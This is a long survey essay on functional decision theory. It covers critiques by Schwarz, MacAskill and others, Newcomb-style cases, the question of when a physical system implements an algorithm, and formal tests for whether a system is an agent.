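This works well in Newcomb's problem if she supposes she was already that kind of agent when the predictor examined her. If she had been a one-boxer then, the million would be in the box. The twin case is harder because the result depends on why the twins are alike. If one factory built both from a single design, supposing a different design changes both, so she should cooperate. But if two engineers on distant planets happened to write the same program, the other engineer would still have written the same thing had this agent been a cooperator. On Schwarz's proposal she should therefore defect, whereas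 under FDT she should cooperate because the two programs compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares meant subjunctive dependence to hold without any shared history, so Schwarz's proposal avoids supposing mathematical impossibilities by giving up part of their theory.

Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* explains when the impossible supposition is needed. The phrase "my decision function" has two readings. If the winning number in a lottery was 7, "suppose the winning number had been even" could mean that 7 had been even, which is impossible, or that another number had won, which is possible. Likewise, an agent may suppose that the function she actually uses had returned something else, or that she had used a different function. According to Kocurek, the second reading is arguably enough for FDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion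 and Death in Damascus.

The two readings lead to the same calculation only if the agent is certain that she would still use the same function if its output were different. Few people could be certain of this, since they don't know which function they use. Kocurek allows for exceptions, such as a person who has learned which function she uses from brain scans, or a decision theorist so convinced of one theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. A program that can read its own code fits the condition much better, and Kocurek notes that FDT was developed with such agents in mind. One could still ask what would have happened if the programmer had written something else, but that is close to Schwarz's question and has the same answer about the engineers on distant planets.

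Kocurek proposes that agents who need the impossible supposition reason by changing what words mean. Someone who asks how many planets there would be if Pluto were one is applying a different definition of "planet", not imagining a larger Pluto. This proposal answers Schwarz's worry about coherence. The theorist who describes the agent keeps the usual meanings of "and" and "not", and the theorist's probabilities obey the usual laws. The agent's own words may follow other rules, so she can be certain of a sentence that she writes as "A and not A" without breaking those laws.

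The proposal is less help in deciding which act is best. If "+" were redefined so that 6288 + 1048 was 3159, the calculators would still display 7336, because the new definition wouldn't change their circuits. To reach FDT's conclusion, the agent has to combine the new meaning with a world in which both machines display 3159. Kocurek's method allows such combinations but leaves it to context which of them are reasonable, and he grants that the problem of counterpossibles remains to that extent. A causal theorist could choose a combination in which the other twin's act stays the same, and a defender of FDT could choose one in which both acts change.

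## Whether a theory should judge acts or procedures, 2018 to 2026

FDT's best-known critics would reject it even if someone solved the problem of counterpossibles and FDT gave a clear verdict in every case. They think a theory of rational choice should judge acts, and that a good algorithm can produce an irrational act. In his 2018 review, Schwarz imagines a person who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who is certain that nobody will blackmail her again. The blackmailer is very good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay. Under FDT, she should refuse, because such a blackmailer rarely blackmails people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since the demand has already arrived and she cannot change that.

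He concedes that this is not much of an argument. Yudkowsky and Soares would call her irrational for paying, and neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. But he also points out that FDT, strangely, recommends refusing because of what happens in situations where she doesn't refuse. The benefit of refusing comes from cases in which no demand arrives, so she has nothing to refuse.

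### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* has much higher stakes. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor makes one mistake in 10²⁴ cases. The predictor also left a note explaining that the prediction was Right, so the bomb is in Left.

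Under both CDT and EDT, the agent should pay the $100. An FDT agent considers what her decision function returns on seeing the bomb, and assumes that the simulation returned the same. Let V be the loss, in dollars, from burning to death. Her expected losses are:

- "Right": about 100
- "Left": 10⁻²⁴ × V

Returning "Left" is better unless V, the value she places on her life, is above 10²⁶, about a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. So at any lower value, she takes Left while looking at the bomb.

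FDT does not always tell people to hold out. In Yudkowsky and Soares's own blackmail case, the agent pays the $1,000 if the blackmailer wrongly targets refusers 0.11% of the time, because refusing would then lose her $1,100 on average. (They print 0.011%, which doesn't fit their other figures.)

MacAskill does not specify what the simulation saw, and a commenter on his LessWrong post points out that this matters. The table gives the expected loss from three policies.

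| Policy | The simulation sees a bomb | The simulation sees an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Left whatever she sees | 10⁻²⁴ × V | 10⁻²⁴ × V |
| Left if it is empty, Right if it holds a bomb | about 100 | 10⁻²⁴ × 100 |
| Right whatever she sees | 100 | 100 |

If the simulation saw an empty box, the second policy is best, and under both FDT and CDT she should take Right when she sees the bomb. The objection therefore works only if the simulation also saw the bomb.

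Another commenter suspected that much of the objection's force comes from the horror of the case. Few people would press a button that paid them $100 and had one chance in 10²⁴ of burning them to death, although they take far greater risks for less whenever they drive to a shop. One can test this by replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. The objection still applies, because an FDT agent knowingly loses $1,000 when she could lose $100.

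### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill draws a general principle from the case and calls it *Guaranteed Payoffs*. If an agent is certain which state she is in and what utility each act would bring, she should choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle. CDT and EDT satisfy it, but FDT violates it in Bomb and in requiring the hitchhiker to pay once she is safe in the city.

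Several commenters used the hitchhiker case against Guaranteed Payoffs, since a driver who can tell that the hitchhiker accepts the principle will leave her in the desert. One of them, who had edited Levinstein and Soares's paper, described a bet much like counterfactual mugging. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin in which she stands to win $2 or lose $1, but it pays her winnings only if it predicts that she would have paid had she lost. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents on average, while one who follows Guaranteed Payoffs never pays and so never wins.

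MacAskill can accept these results. He agrees that it is often good to be the kind of person who pays, and denies only that paying is rational once the coin has landed. A defender of FDT has to answer him by explaining why the agent should still care about outcomes she knows did not happen.

Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the critique, thinks taking Left is best given the probabilities that define the problem. He compares someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who takes an excellent bet, loses, and then calls the bet foolish. The comparison isn't quite right, because the agent in front of the boxes still has a decision to make and the gambler doesn't. Demski's better argument is that a decision problem should include a way of putting agents into it. Since the error rate is part of Bomb, he thinks one should judge a policy by how it does across everything that could have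 happened. In game theory terms, he wants the best strategy for the whole game, while CDT requires the best move at every point the player might reach. Selten used a requirement like CDT's to rule out the shopkeeper's threat.

Soares defends FDT differently. In notes to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, published in 2022, he accepts that agents should take guaranteed payoffs but denies that FDT passes them up. A critic supposes that if the hitchhiker refused to pay, she would still be in the city with her money, whereas Soares supposes that she would have died in the desert, because a driver who predicts accurately would have left her there. Under his supposition, paying has the higher payoff. He grants that a critic may reply that this supposition is wrong about the world, since the hitchhiker remembers the ride.

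He tried to justify it by dividing the problem into cases. If the driver misjudged her, everyone agrees that she should keep the money. If the driver judged her correctly, then "she reaches the city and doesn't pay" is impossible, so critics should not count it among her options. Carlsmith suggested she could answer that if she doesn't pay, she must be in the case where the driver misjudged her, where keeping the money is right. Soares objected that this treats the driver's accuracy as something she controls. But Carlsmith's answer requires her only to draw a conclusion from being in the city, not to control the driver's accuracy. The disagreement is again about whether she may use what she has seen to rule out cases before she chooses.

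### Criteria and procedures

MacAskill distinguishes a *criterion of rightness* from a *decision procedure*, which correspond to reading a rule as a standard and as a procedure. He illustrates the difference with chess. Checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria, and finds it unclear what FDT is supposed to evaluate.

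Yudkowsky and Soares usually write about how much utility "FDT agents" get. MacAskill takes them to be asking which procedure is best for an agent to run, and then calling an act right if that procedure produces it. Some moral philosophers judge acts in a similar way, by whether the acts follow the best set of rules. If FDT judges acts this way, it is not a direct rival to CDT.

FDT may not be the best procedure either. Russell and Subramanian showed that the best program depends on the machine and the environment. MacAskill observes that if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, nobody should want their daughter to follow it. Nobody could run the full calculation of FDT, CDT or EDT at every moment, and he is glad that he relies on rough habits instead. Demski replies that evaluating only what an algorithm returns for one particular input avoids this last problem, because it doesn't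 require the agent to use FDT all the time.

A case from Schwarz, called Procreation, raises a further problem for reading FDT as a procedure that is good for the agent who runs it. A woman knows that having children would make her miserable. She also thinks that her father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose that a childless life is worth 100 to her, a life with children 40, and never having existed 0, and that her father followed FDT with probability 0.7. She then compares these values:

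- FDT returns "have children": 40
- FDT returns "don't": 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 30

So she has children and is miserable. An engineer who was designing only this woman would make her childless, because her own disposition has no effect on her father. FDT recommends children because it considers what would follow if *everyone* who runs the function got a different output. (One reader of the review objected that if every ancestor had followed FDT, the family could never have started. Schwarz's case needs only the father to have followed it, and only probably.)

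MacAskill prefers what he calls *global* CDT, which applies CDT's standard to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. Like Parfit in his reply to Gauthier, he can then say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates.

Demski answers that an algorithm's output for a given input is one more thing to evaluate. In Bomb, changing that output would also change what the simulation does, so by global CDT the best output is "Left". The best act is still to take Right. The woman in front of the boxes cannot both output "Left" and take Right, and global CDT has no rule for which of the two evaluations she should follow. MacAskill follows the evaluation of the act, but the general idea of evaluating everything does not support that choice.

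Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the other verdict on the grounds that a correct theory should endorse its own use, and CDT does not. A CDT agent who could rewrite herself would make herself take one box if the predictor examined her after the change, but still take both if it had examined her before. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept this and see nothing irrational in it. MacAskill's distinction between a criterion and a procedure also weakens the argument, because a criterion can consistently recommend against its own use, even if it is a problem for a procedure to do so. A utilitarian, for example, may do less good if she thinks about utility before every act, and her theory may then tell her to stop.

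### Who gets more utility

Yudkowsky and Soares rest most of their case on the claim that FDT agents end up with more utility. Whether they do depends on which agents one compares. Take Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, with transparent boxes and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Suppose that anyone who finds the large box empty takes the $1,000. The average winnings are:

| | Everyone who plays | Only those who see the million |
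|---|---|---|
| FDT agents | 990,010 | 1,000,000 |
| CDT and EDT agents | 11,000 | 1,001,000 |

FDT agents do far better overall because 99% of them see the million, compared with 1% of the others. But among agents in the same situation, CDT and EDT agents always do at least as well as FDT agents. Schwarz thinks comparing agents in the same situation is the better test. He would judge a theory by how it does across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them, though he admits he can't prove that his test is the right one. Demski wants every problem to come with an account of how agents get into it, so he has to use the overall comparison.

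Schwarz also doubts that an agent needs FDT to get its advantages. Suppose twin prisoners will each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A prisoner who cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own wants to minimise the total. If her twin stays silent, her own silence makes the total two years instead of ten, and if her twin confesses, the total is ten either way. She can therefore follow CDT and stay silent. Likewise, a proud person may prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. Schwarz would build an agent for the real world by giving it such preferences and having it follow CDT. It would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but he thinks such situations almost never arise.

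A 2026 post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, claims that EDT agents do best on average in the smoking lesion problem, because they smoke less and non-smokers are healthier. This is a mistake unless the lesion also affects which theory people follow. If one person in ten has the lesion, whatever theory she follows, then EDT and CDT agents get cancer at the same rate, 10.8%, and the EDT agents also miss the pleasure of smoking.

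### When a problem is fair

Causal decision theorists have long complained that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. The complaint has some force, because one can always invent a problem that rewards a bad rule. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who gives a fortune to everyone who follows "alphabetical decision theory", which selects whichever act comes first in the alphabet, but nobody would take the fortune as evidence for the rule.

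Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons for treating Newcomb's problem differently from the alphabetical predictor. First, when EDT was the main theory that favoured taking one box, critics could cite its refusal to smoke in the smoking lesion problem as separate evidence that it was confused. FDT takes one box and also smokes, so critics need other evidence against it. Second, the alphabetical predictor rewards people for how they decide, while Newcomb's predictor considers only what they will do, so someone who predictably takes one box out of superstition also gets the million. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They have found no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival.

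Schwarz replies that the conclusion changes with the meaning of "depends". A causal theorist will say that the outcome in Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent cannot affect, so the problem isn't fair. If "depends" instead means that the act is evidence for the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. FDT does best only if "depends" has a meaning close to the one FDT itself uses.

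The 2026 post describes a reversed predictor, who gives a million dollars to anyone who *would* take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The post argues that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, because it too ties money to a person's choice in a decision problem. But Yudkowsky and Soares had already excluded such cases, since the reversed predictor rewards behaviour in a different problem from the one at hand. An FDT agent can also adapt if she knows that both predictors are examining the same future choice. She takes both boxes, because that brings her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. She loses only if the reversed predictor bases its payment on what she would do in a Newcomb problem where she hadn't heard of the reward.

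Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their definition of a fair problem is unfinished. Suppose a game punishes anyone who acts as a certain copy of an FDT agent does. The payoff depends only on what people do, so the game looks fair, but an FDT agent always loses and others may win. To compare the theories properly, one would give a CDT agent a game built around a copy of that CDT agent, but nobody has a general method for translating problems from one agent to another. Rewarding a choice does differ from rewarding a way of choosing, but the claim that FDT wins every fair problem remains a conjecture because nobody has defined the class of fair problems.

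### Which copy is choosing

So far the critics have assumed that there is one agent in front of the boxes and that the simulation is something else. Carlsmith questioned how separate an agent is from its copy by imagining two identical deterministic programs in identical rooms light years apart, each with a whiteboard. If one program wants certain words to appear on the distant board, it only has to write them on its own. Carlsmith concluded that agents can in some sense control things they do not cause, which he found very strange.

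Soares replied that it is strange only if "you" refers to a single body. If two copies have observed exactly the same things, he argued, no further fact makes one of them "you", and the choice happens in both places. He also distinguished a person from the much smaller part of her that makes a given decision. Two strangers may each work out that hunting together works better than hunting alone. The same short calculation controls what both do, but neither stranger controls the other. Soares therefore denied that he personally controls the past, but held that his decision algorithm controls what happens after each place where it runs. Carlsmith answered that the idea would still feel like magic to him because he identifies with his whole self, and that they might be disagreeing only about how to talk.

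If the two copies really are one agent, it makes little sense to judge what one body does as though the other could act differently. But Soares's second distinction limits how far this argument helps in Bomb. A predictor may need to copy only the part of the woman that chooses between boxes. In that case the woman, who will burn, is plainly distinct from the copy.

Another reply is that she can't tell whether she is the woman or the simulation. One commenter on MacAskill's post argued that an agent who sees the bomb is almost certainly the simulation and should therefore take Left. This is true only of agents who would take Left. Suppose the simulation always sees a bomb, and being simulated feels no different from being real. Someone who would take Left almost never faces a real bomb, so if she sees one she is almost certainly simulated, and taking Left will save the real person $100. Someone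 who would take Right sees the bomb twice, once in the simulation and once in reality, so her chance of being real is 1/2 and taking Left is far too dangerous. If she values her life at $10 million, the argument supports taking Left only if she was already more than 99.999% sure that she would.

The argument also assumes that the simulation cares about the real person. A purely selfish agent would take Right, because if she is simulated she will vanish whatever she does. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, since it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The commenter who pointed this out agreed that a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. But if she had made no commitment, the commenter saw no way to show that taking Right was irrational, except by showing that her selfish values were wrong.

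Bentham's Bulldog rejects this line of thought by stipulating that the simulation is not conscious, so the woman knows she isn't the simulation. A critic of the post replied that if she can notice this difference, the simulation will predict her choice poorly. That doesn't follow, because an unconscious simulation could still return "I am conscious, so I am not the simulation" and then choose as she does. The stipulation therefore removes her doubt about whether she is the simulation, but it doesn't affect FDT's own argument for Left, which requires only that the same function run in both places.

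### The dispute in 2026

The post adds a case in which the reward comes decades before the act. A predictor puts everyone into a deep sleep and simulates each person. It wakes only those it expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, for no further benefit, and it is right 99.9% of the time. Under FDT, a woman who woke thirty years ago should cut off her leg if waking was worth much more to her than the leg.

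This case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, except that nobody benefits from the lost leg. If people who would pay the driver refuse to pick up the saw, that is some evidence that they pay out of gratitude or fairness rather than for FDT's reason.

According to the post, decision theories are theories of which acts are rational, while what dispositions to have and how to program an AI are separate questions. One reader complained that this wins the argument by definition. The post also appeals to expert opinion, claiming that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. (An earlier version, since corrected, counted Levinstein as a supporter.) Another reader answered that many philosophers outside universities, including some at AI companies, accept some form of it. Neither side cited a survey. The experts' agreement is some evidence against FDT, but they may agree largely because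 they share the view that a decision theory should judge acts, which is the point in dispute.

A more useful exchange concerned what an agent can do before anyone predicts her behaviour. Suppose a homeowner hiring a house-sitter can tell whether an applicant would steal. Defenders of FDT say that a selfish CDT agent will lose the job and should therefore adopt FDT. A reader asked why "decide to follow FDT" is among her options when other ways of binding herself are not. If she can change her future behaviour by deciding to, CDT already recommends becoming honest before the interview, because this will cause the homeowner to hire her, so she needs no new theory. FDT recommends something different only when the prediction was made before she had any chance to change, as when a predictor examined her in childhood. But then changing her mind now can no longer cause anyone to treat her better.

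## When a physical system counts as running an algorithm

Under FDT, an agent should consider every physical system that computes her decision function, so the theory depends on there being facts about which systems do. In 1967, Putnam gave a reason to doubt that there are such facts when he remarked that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. He treated this as a technicality at the time, but by 1988 he had made it part of his case against his own earlier view of the mind, and he offered a proof that any ordinary object, such as a rock, runs every finite automaton that takes no input. If he was right, a person who chooses the output of such an automaton also chooses the output of every rock.

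### Putnam's rock

Take an automaton with three states, like a simple traffic light that goes from red to green, from green to amber and from amber back to red. By Putnam's argument, a rock runs this automaton between 12:00 and 12:06. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because light and gravity from its changing surroundings keep affecting it. Let r1 stand for all the conditions it passes through in the first minute, r2 for those in the second, and so on up to r6. Now define three states of the rock:

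- "red" is r1 or r4
- "green" is r2 or r5
- "amber" is r3 or r6

The rock goes through red, green, amber, red, green and amber, as the automaton requires. Putnam added that each state causes the next, because someone who knew the rock's condition, its surroundings and the laws of physics could work out what the rock would do. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs.

Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, since a rock lacks the inputs and outputs they require. He argued that anything that behaves as if it had a certain internal organization really has it. Functionalism would then be no different from behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of how one is disposed to behave. There would also be no fact about whether an agent calculates expected utilities or looks up her acts in a table, provided that she does the same things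 either way.

### What implementation requires

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that the rock matches only a single run of the traffic light. An object runs the automaton only if it would go from the red state to green however it had come to be in red. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock would have cooled and entered a condition to which Putnam's definitions assign no colour. Putnam's imaginary observer predicts the rock's behaviour correctly only because she also knows its surroundings during the minute she is predicting.

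The rock also has nothing that corresponds to states the light could enter but doesn't. Suppose the light has a fourth state, "flashing", which an engineer can switch on by hand and which leads to red. None of the rock's conditions counts as flashing, and nothing about the rock ensures that flashing would lead to red.

However, Chalmers shows that a slightly more complicated object avoids both objections. It needs a clock that reliably goes through a series of readings and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, one can label the clock's readings red, green, amber and so on. With the dial at 2, one can label the first reading flashing, the second red and the third green. Every transition in the automaton's table now holds, including those that never happen. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because they can only follow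 a fixed sequence of states.

Inputs make the requirement harder to meet. If a traffic light stays red until a car arrives, its next state depends on whether there is a car, whereas a clock moves on regardless. But an object that records all its inputs can still meet the requirement. Each history of inputs leaves it in a different condition, and one can label that condition with the state the automaton would have reached. Chalmers imagines two machines that output 0 whatever number they receive. One does nothing else, while the other first tests whether the number is prime. If someone adds a dial and an input recorder to the first machine, it also runs the second machine's automaton by this definition, although it never tests whether a number is prime.

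Chalmers therefore describes a machine's state as a list of values and adds the requirement that a separate region of the object hold each value. The prime tester might hold the number in one region and the divisor it is trying in another. Every combination of a number and a divisor, including those that never come up, must lead to the right next combination. The recorder does not meet this requirement because it has no separate regions for the number and the divisor.

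An object could still satisfy Chalmers's definition without doing the calculation if each of its parts recorded the previous contents of all the parts. With three parts, the records would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. No such object could exist in practice, but Chalmers admits that his definition should exclude it anyway. Very simple automata are also still easy to run, and everything runs the one-state automaton. A computer or a brain runs many complex automata at once. Chalmers sees no problem in this, since for each automaton there is still a fact about whether the object runs it.

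The requirement of separate regions may be too strict, because computers move data around in memory and a value may have no fixed location. But if we drop the requirement without replacing it, we can define the "parts" by arbitrary labels, and the recorder again counts as running the algorithm.

Researchers who study neural networks face the same difficulty. To test whether a network runs a certain algorithm, they change the internal activity they think represents one of the algorithm's variables and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. A network may spread one variable over many units, so they first translate its activity into a different set of coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that if this translation can be arbitrarily complex, nearly any network matches any algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*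 (2025) gives rough conditions for this result: the network must produce the right outputs, be large enough to contain the algorithm, and lose almost no information from one layer to the next.

In the experiments in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, complicated translations produced nearly perfect matches even for networks that could not do the task, while linear translations did so only for fully trained networks. The paper suggests testing a translation on data not used to find it. Such limits on translations can serve the same purpose as Chalmers's separate regions, but researchers have to decide how strict to make them.

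### Calculators with reversed signs

MacAskill raises a similar problem for FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a foreign calculator identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. For 6288 + 1048 it displays −7336. If the minus sign means what it means here, the calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, but if people in that country write positive numbers with a minus sign, it just adds them. MacAskill thinks there is no fact, beyond the two physical processes, about whether the calculators run the same algorithm. He concludes that FDT could recommend one box or two in Newcomb's problem, depending on how one interprets the output of the predictor's simulation.

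Chalmers's definition does not settle which interpretation is right, because both calculators have suitable parts and transitions either way. He says only that there will usually be further restrictions on how one may label inputs and outputs. But FDT may not need an answer. A commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that a fixed translation turns each calculator's behaviour into the other's. Even if the foreign calculator runs a different algorithm, its display depends on the same sum. If the sum were 3159, ours would show 3159 and the foreign one −3159, whatever the minus sign means. Similarly, if a simulation returns "une boîte" whenever the agent returns "one box", the agent only needs to know what the predictor does when it reads the French.

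MacAskill also worries that some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. The agent would then have to suppose that the economy changes whenever she considers a different choice. Under Chalmers's requirements, matching one run of her algorithm is not enough, as with the rock and the traffic light, because the match would fail if the inputs had been different. If the economy had the right parts and would have responded correctly to every input, it would be a copy of her algorithm, and an FDT agent should accept that it would change with her choice. The translation must also be simple, because a translation that did the calculation itself could match her algorithm with almost anything.

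### Predictors that run nothing like the agent's algorithm

A predictor can also be accurate without computing anything like what the agent computes. In MacAskill's examples, the predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, or might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that the agent will struggle to leave the box behind. FDT then seems to recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would give the same answer as CDT in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

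Several commenters were happy with that answer because nationality, like eye colour, doesn't depend on what the agent decides. MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. That is a fair description of EDT's case, but FDT's defenders have a different reason, which applies only to some predictors.

Dependence may also be partial. Demski supposes that a tenth of Scots take both boxes because they read a certain fairy tale as children. If one of these people considers taking one box, perhaps she should suppose that the others would too. This would change the statistics for Scots slightly, though perhaps not enough to change the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that errors in a predictor's model weaken the dependence without removing it.

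Let w be the probability that the prediction follows the output of the agent's function, and suppose that otherwise the prediction depends on something unrelated to that output. If she sets her function to "one box" instead of "both", she raises the probability of getting the million by w and gives up $1,000. As in Sjölander's calculation with the same amounts, one-boxing is better when this increase is more than 0.001. The value of w is 0 for the predictor who knows only that the agent is English and close to 1 for one who runs a nearly perfect simulation.

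The number w also helps with MacAskill's objection that tiny physical changes could reverse FDT's advice. He imagines a lesion that makes people take one box and also causes the million to be there, without anyone making a prediction. Under FDT, this is a mere correlation, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. But if someone examines the lesion, works out what the agent will do and fills the box accordingly, that person looks like a predictor, and FDT seems to recommend taking one box. In intermediate cases, the examiner only partly understands what he is doing, or the lesion gradually becomes more complicated until it works like a predictor itself. MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny change somewhere in such a series could determine how many boxes to take.

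Commenters replied that every rule that picks the best option has sudden jumps. If one hotel slowly raises its price, a one-penny increase eventually makes a traveller switch to another, but the two hotels are then almost equally good, so her choice hardly matters. If an examiner either computes the agent's function or doesn't, however, a tiny change in the examiner may make w jump from 0 to 1. The advantage of one-boxing over two-boxing then jumps from −$1,000 to $999,000. The commenters' reply therefore works only if w can rise gradually, in which case the advice changes at w = 0.001, where the two options are worth the same.

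### Uncertainty and degrees of similarity

The agent's uncertainty could make w rise gradually. In the formal version of FDT, the graph of dependencies is part of her model of the world, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare the possibilities she considers to notes on scratch paper. Demski suggests treating these dependencies as subjective, as Bayesians treat probabilities. Then w can be her credence that the examiner's method follows her reasoning, and it can rise smoothly as she learns more about him.

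But suppose she knows every physical detail and still can't decide whether the examiner computes her function. If MacAskill is right, there is nothing left for her to find out, and any value she gives w is a convention. Demski replies that other theories need facts about computation too. For example, anyone who thinks an animal's suffering depends on which computations its brain performs must accept that there is a fact about which ones it performs. This reply doesn't work against someone who rejects that view of suffering.

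One could also measure how similar two programs are. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no exact relation between programs captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* says that whether two programs implement the same algorithm is a subjective decision.

A more recent paper, also titled *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), proposes measuring the distance between programs by chains of transformations that don't change a program's results. It rejects computing the same function as too loose a test, because a fast method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of towns would then count as the same algorithm as trying every network. But the distance applies only to programs that compute the same function, so it can't measure how closely a predictor who sometimes errs resembles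 the agent.

FDT avoids this problem because it only requires two systems to compute the same function. The input recorder is not a problem for it either, since it creates doubt about how a device reaches its outputs but not about what they are. Yet sameness of function may be too weak a requirement for FDT as well. Suppose an agent's decision function returns "cooperate" in a certain prisoner's dilemma, and her opponent is a machine that can only output "cooperate". They return the same output in this dilemma, but if she considers defecting, she should not suppose that the machine would defect too.

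A defender of FDT could require the machine to match the agent's function across many problems, but would then have to specify which ones. The defender could instead require the machine to reach its output by similar steps, but this again raises the question of when two algorithms are the same.

### Tests for finding an agent

All these arguments concern what an agent computes, given that there is one. One can also ask how to tell, from a physical or causal description, whether a system is an agent. Dennett gave the best-known answer. To predict a chess computer's next move, one can ignore its circuits, assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and expect a good move. Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*. Taking the *physical stance* means predicting what the computer will do from the laws that govern its parts.

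One way to decide whether a system is an agent is to compare predictions based on its physics with predictions from the intentional stance, which attributes beliefs and goals to it. The system is treated as an agent if the intentional stance does better. The verdict seems to depend on who is predicting, since someone who could follow every electron in a chess computer could predict its moves without mentioning winning. Dennett thought that even this observer would miss a real pattern, such as the fact that many chess computers with quite different circuits would make the same move.

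"Agents and Devices" (2018), by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, presents a way to calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. The method applies Bayes' rule to a record of what the system observed and did, starting from prior probabilities for two kinds of description. A *device* description lists an output for each input, while an *agent* description gives a goal and derives the outputs from it.

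Suppose an animal faces ten different situations, can move in four directions in each, and makes ten moves that all lead towards the same place. If every possible list of moves is equally likely for a device, the probability that it would make these moves is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. For an agent that always takes the best route to one of 20 equally likely places, the probability of the same moves is 1/20. Starting from even odds, the animal is about 52,000 times as likely to be an agent as a device. But if an observer gives a tenth of her probability for devices to the rule "move towards the strongest smell", which predicts the same ten moves, the animal is about twice as likely to be a device as an agent. The conclusion depends on which simple mechanisms the observer thought of beforehand.

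*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) uses a test of consistency instead of a comparison of predictions. The test applies to a machine and a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of decision problems in which some facts are hidden. The machine passes the test if one can interpret its internal states as probabilities for the hidden facts, so that the states change as a Bayesian's probabilities would and the machine always does what is best given those probabilities.

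Suppose food is equally likely to be behind a left or a right door, and each signal in a series indicates the correct door with probability 0.8. After each signal, the machine selects a door and scores a point if it is right, but it gets no feedback on its score. A counter passes the test if it adds 1 for "left", subtracts 1 for "right", and selects the left door when the count is above zero and the right door when it is below. A count of 1 represents a probability of 0.8 that the food is on the left, and a count of 2 represents a probability of 0.94. A counter that can't go above 2 fails, because a third "left" should raise the probability further.

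Whether a system passes the test depends on the problem. The same counter also passes if the signals are right only 60% of the time, with a count of 1 representing a probability of 0.6. Even a rock passes if the signals carry no information and all acts are equally good. In these problems the surroundings respond only to the machine's acts, so EDT, CDT and FDT recommend the same acts, and the test cannot show which of these decision theories the machine follows.

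"Discovering Agents" (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their acts affected the world differently, and uses experiments to identify them. The experimenter chooses some variables and changes how they depend on one another, and an algorithm identifies which of these dependencies respond to changes in the others. Suppose a mouse always turns left in a maze because left leads to cheese. If the experimenter rearranges the maze so that right leads to cheese, the mouse will learn to turn right, whereas water flowing through the maze would not change course to reach the cheese.

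Whether a system counts as an agent depends on which variables the model includes and how long the system has to adapt. If someone rewires a heater so that the "on" signal cools the room, the thermostat will still send that signal when the room is cold. Because it doesn't adapt, the thermostat alone is not an agent. If the model also includes an engineer who would notice and fix the wiring, the thermostat and engineer together do adapt.

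Experiments of this kind could also help distinguish decision theories. Suppose a predictor who copies the agent's reasoning is replaced by one who is just as accurate but predicts from a gene that the agent can't detect. An FDT agent should switch from taking one box to taking both, while an EDT agent should keep taking one and a CDT agent should keep taking both.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition based on Kenton's. Among other things, the system must be able to represent how acts are related to outcomes. Applying this requirement involves deciding which internal states count as such a representation, which is again a question about implementation.

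*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that no test for agency can avoid choices like these. On its account, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own acts, pursue a goal and adapt. Judging whether a system has these four properties requires a *frame*, which is a set of choices about each one. For the thermostat, one must decide whether the system includes the engineer, which variables could count as causes of its switching, what principle distinguishes a system that pursues a temperature of 20 degrees from one that simply settles there, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. The paper holds that these choices are arbitrary, so whether a system counts as an agent is always relative to them.

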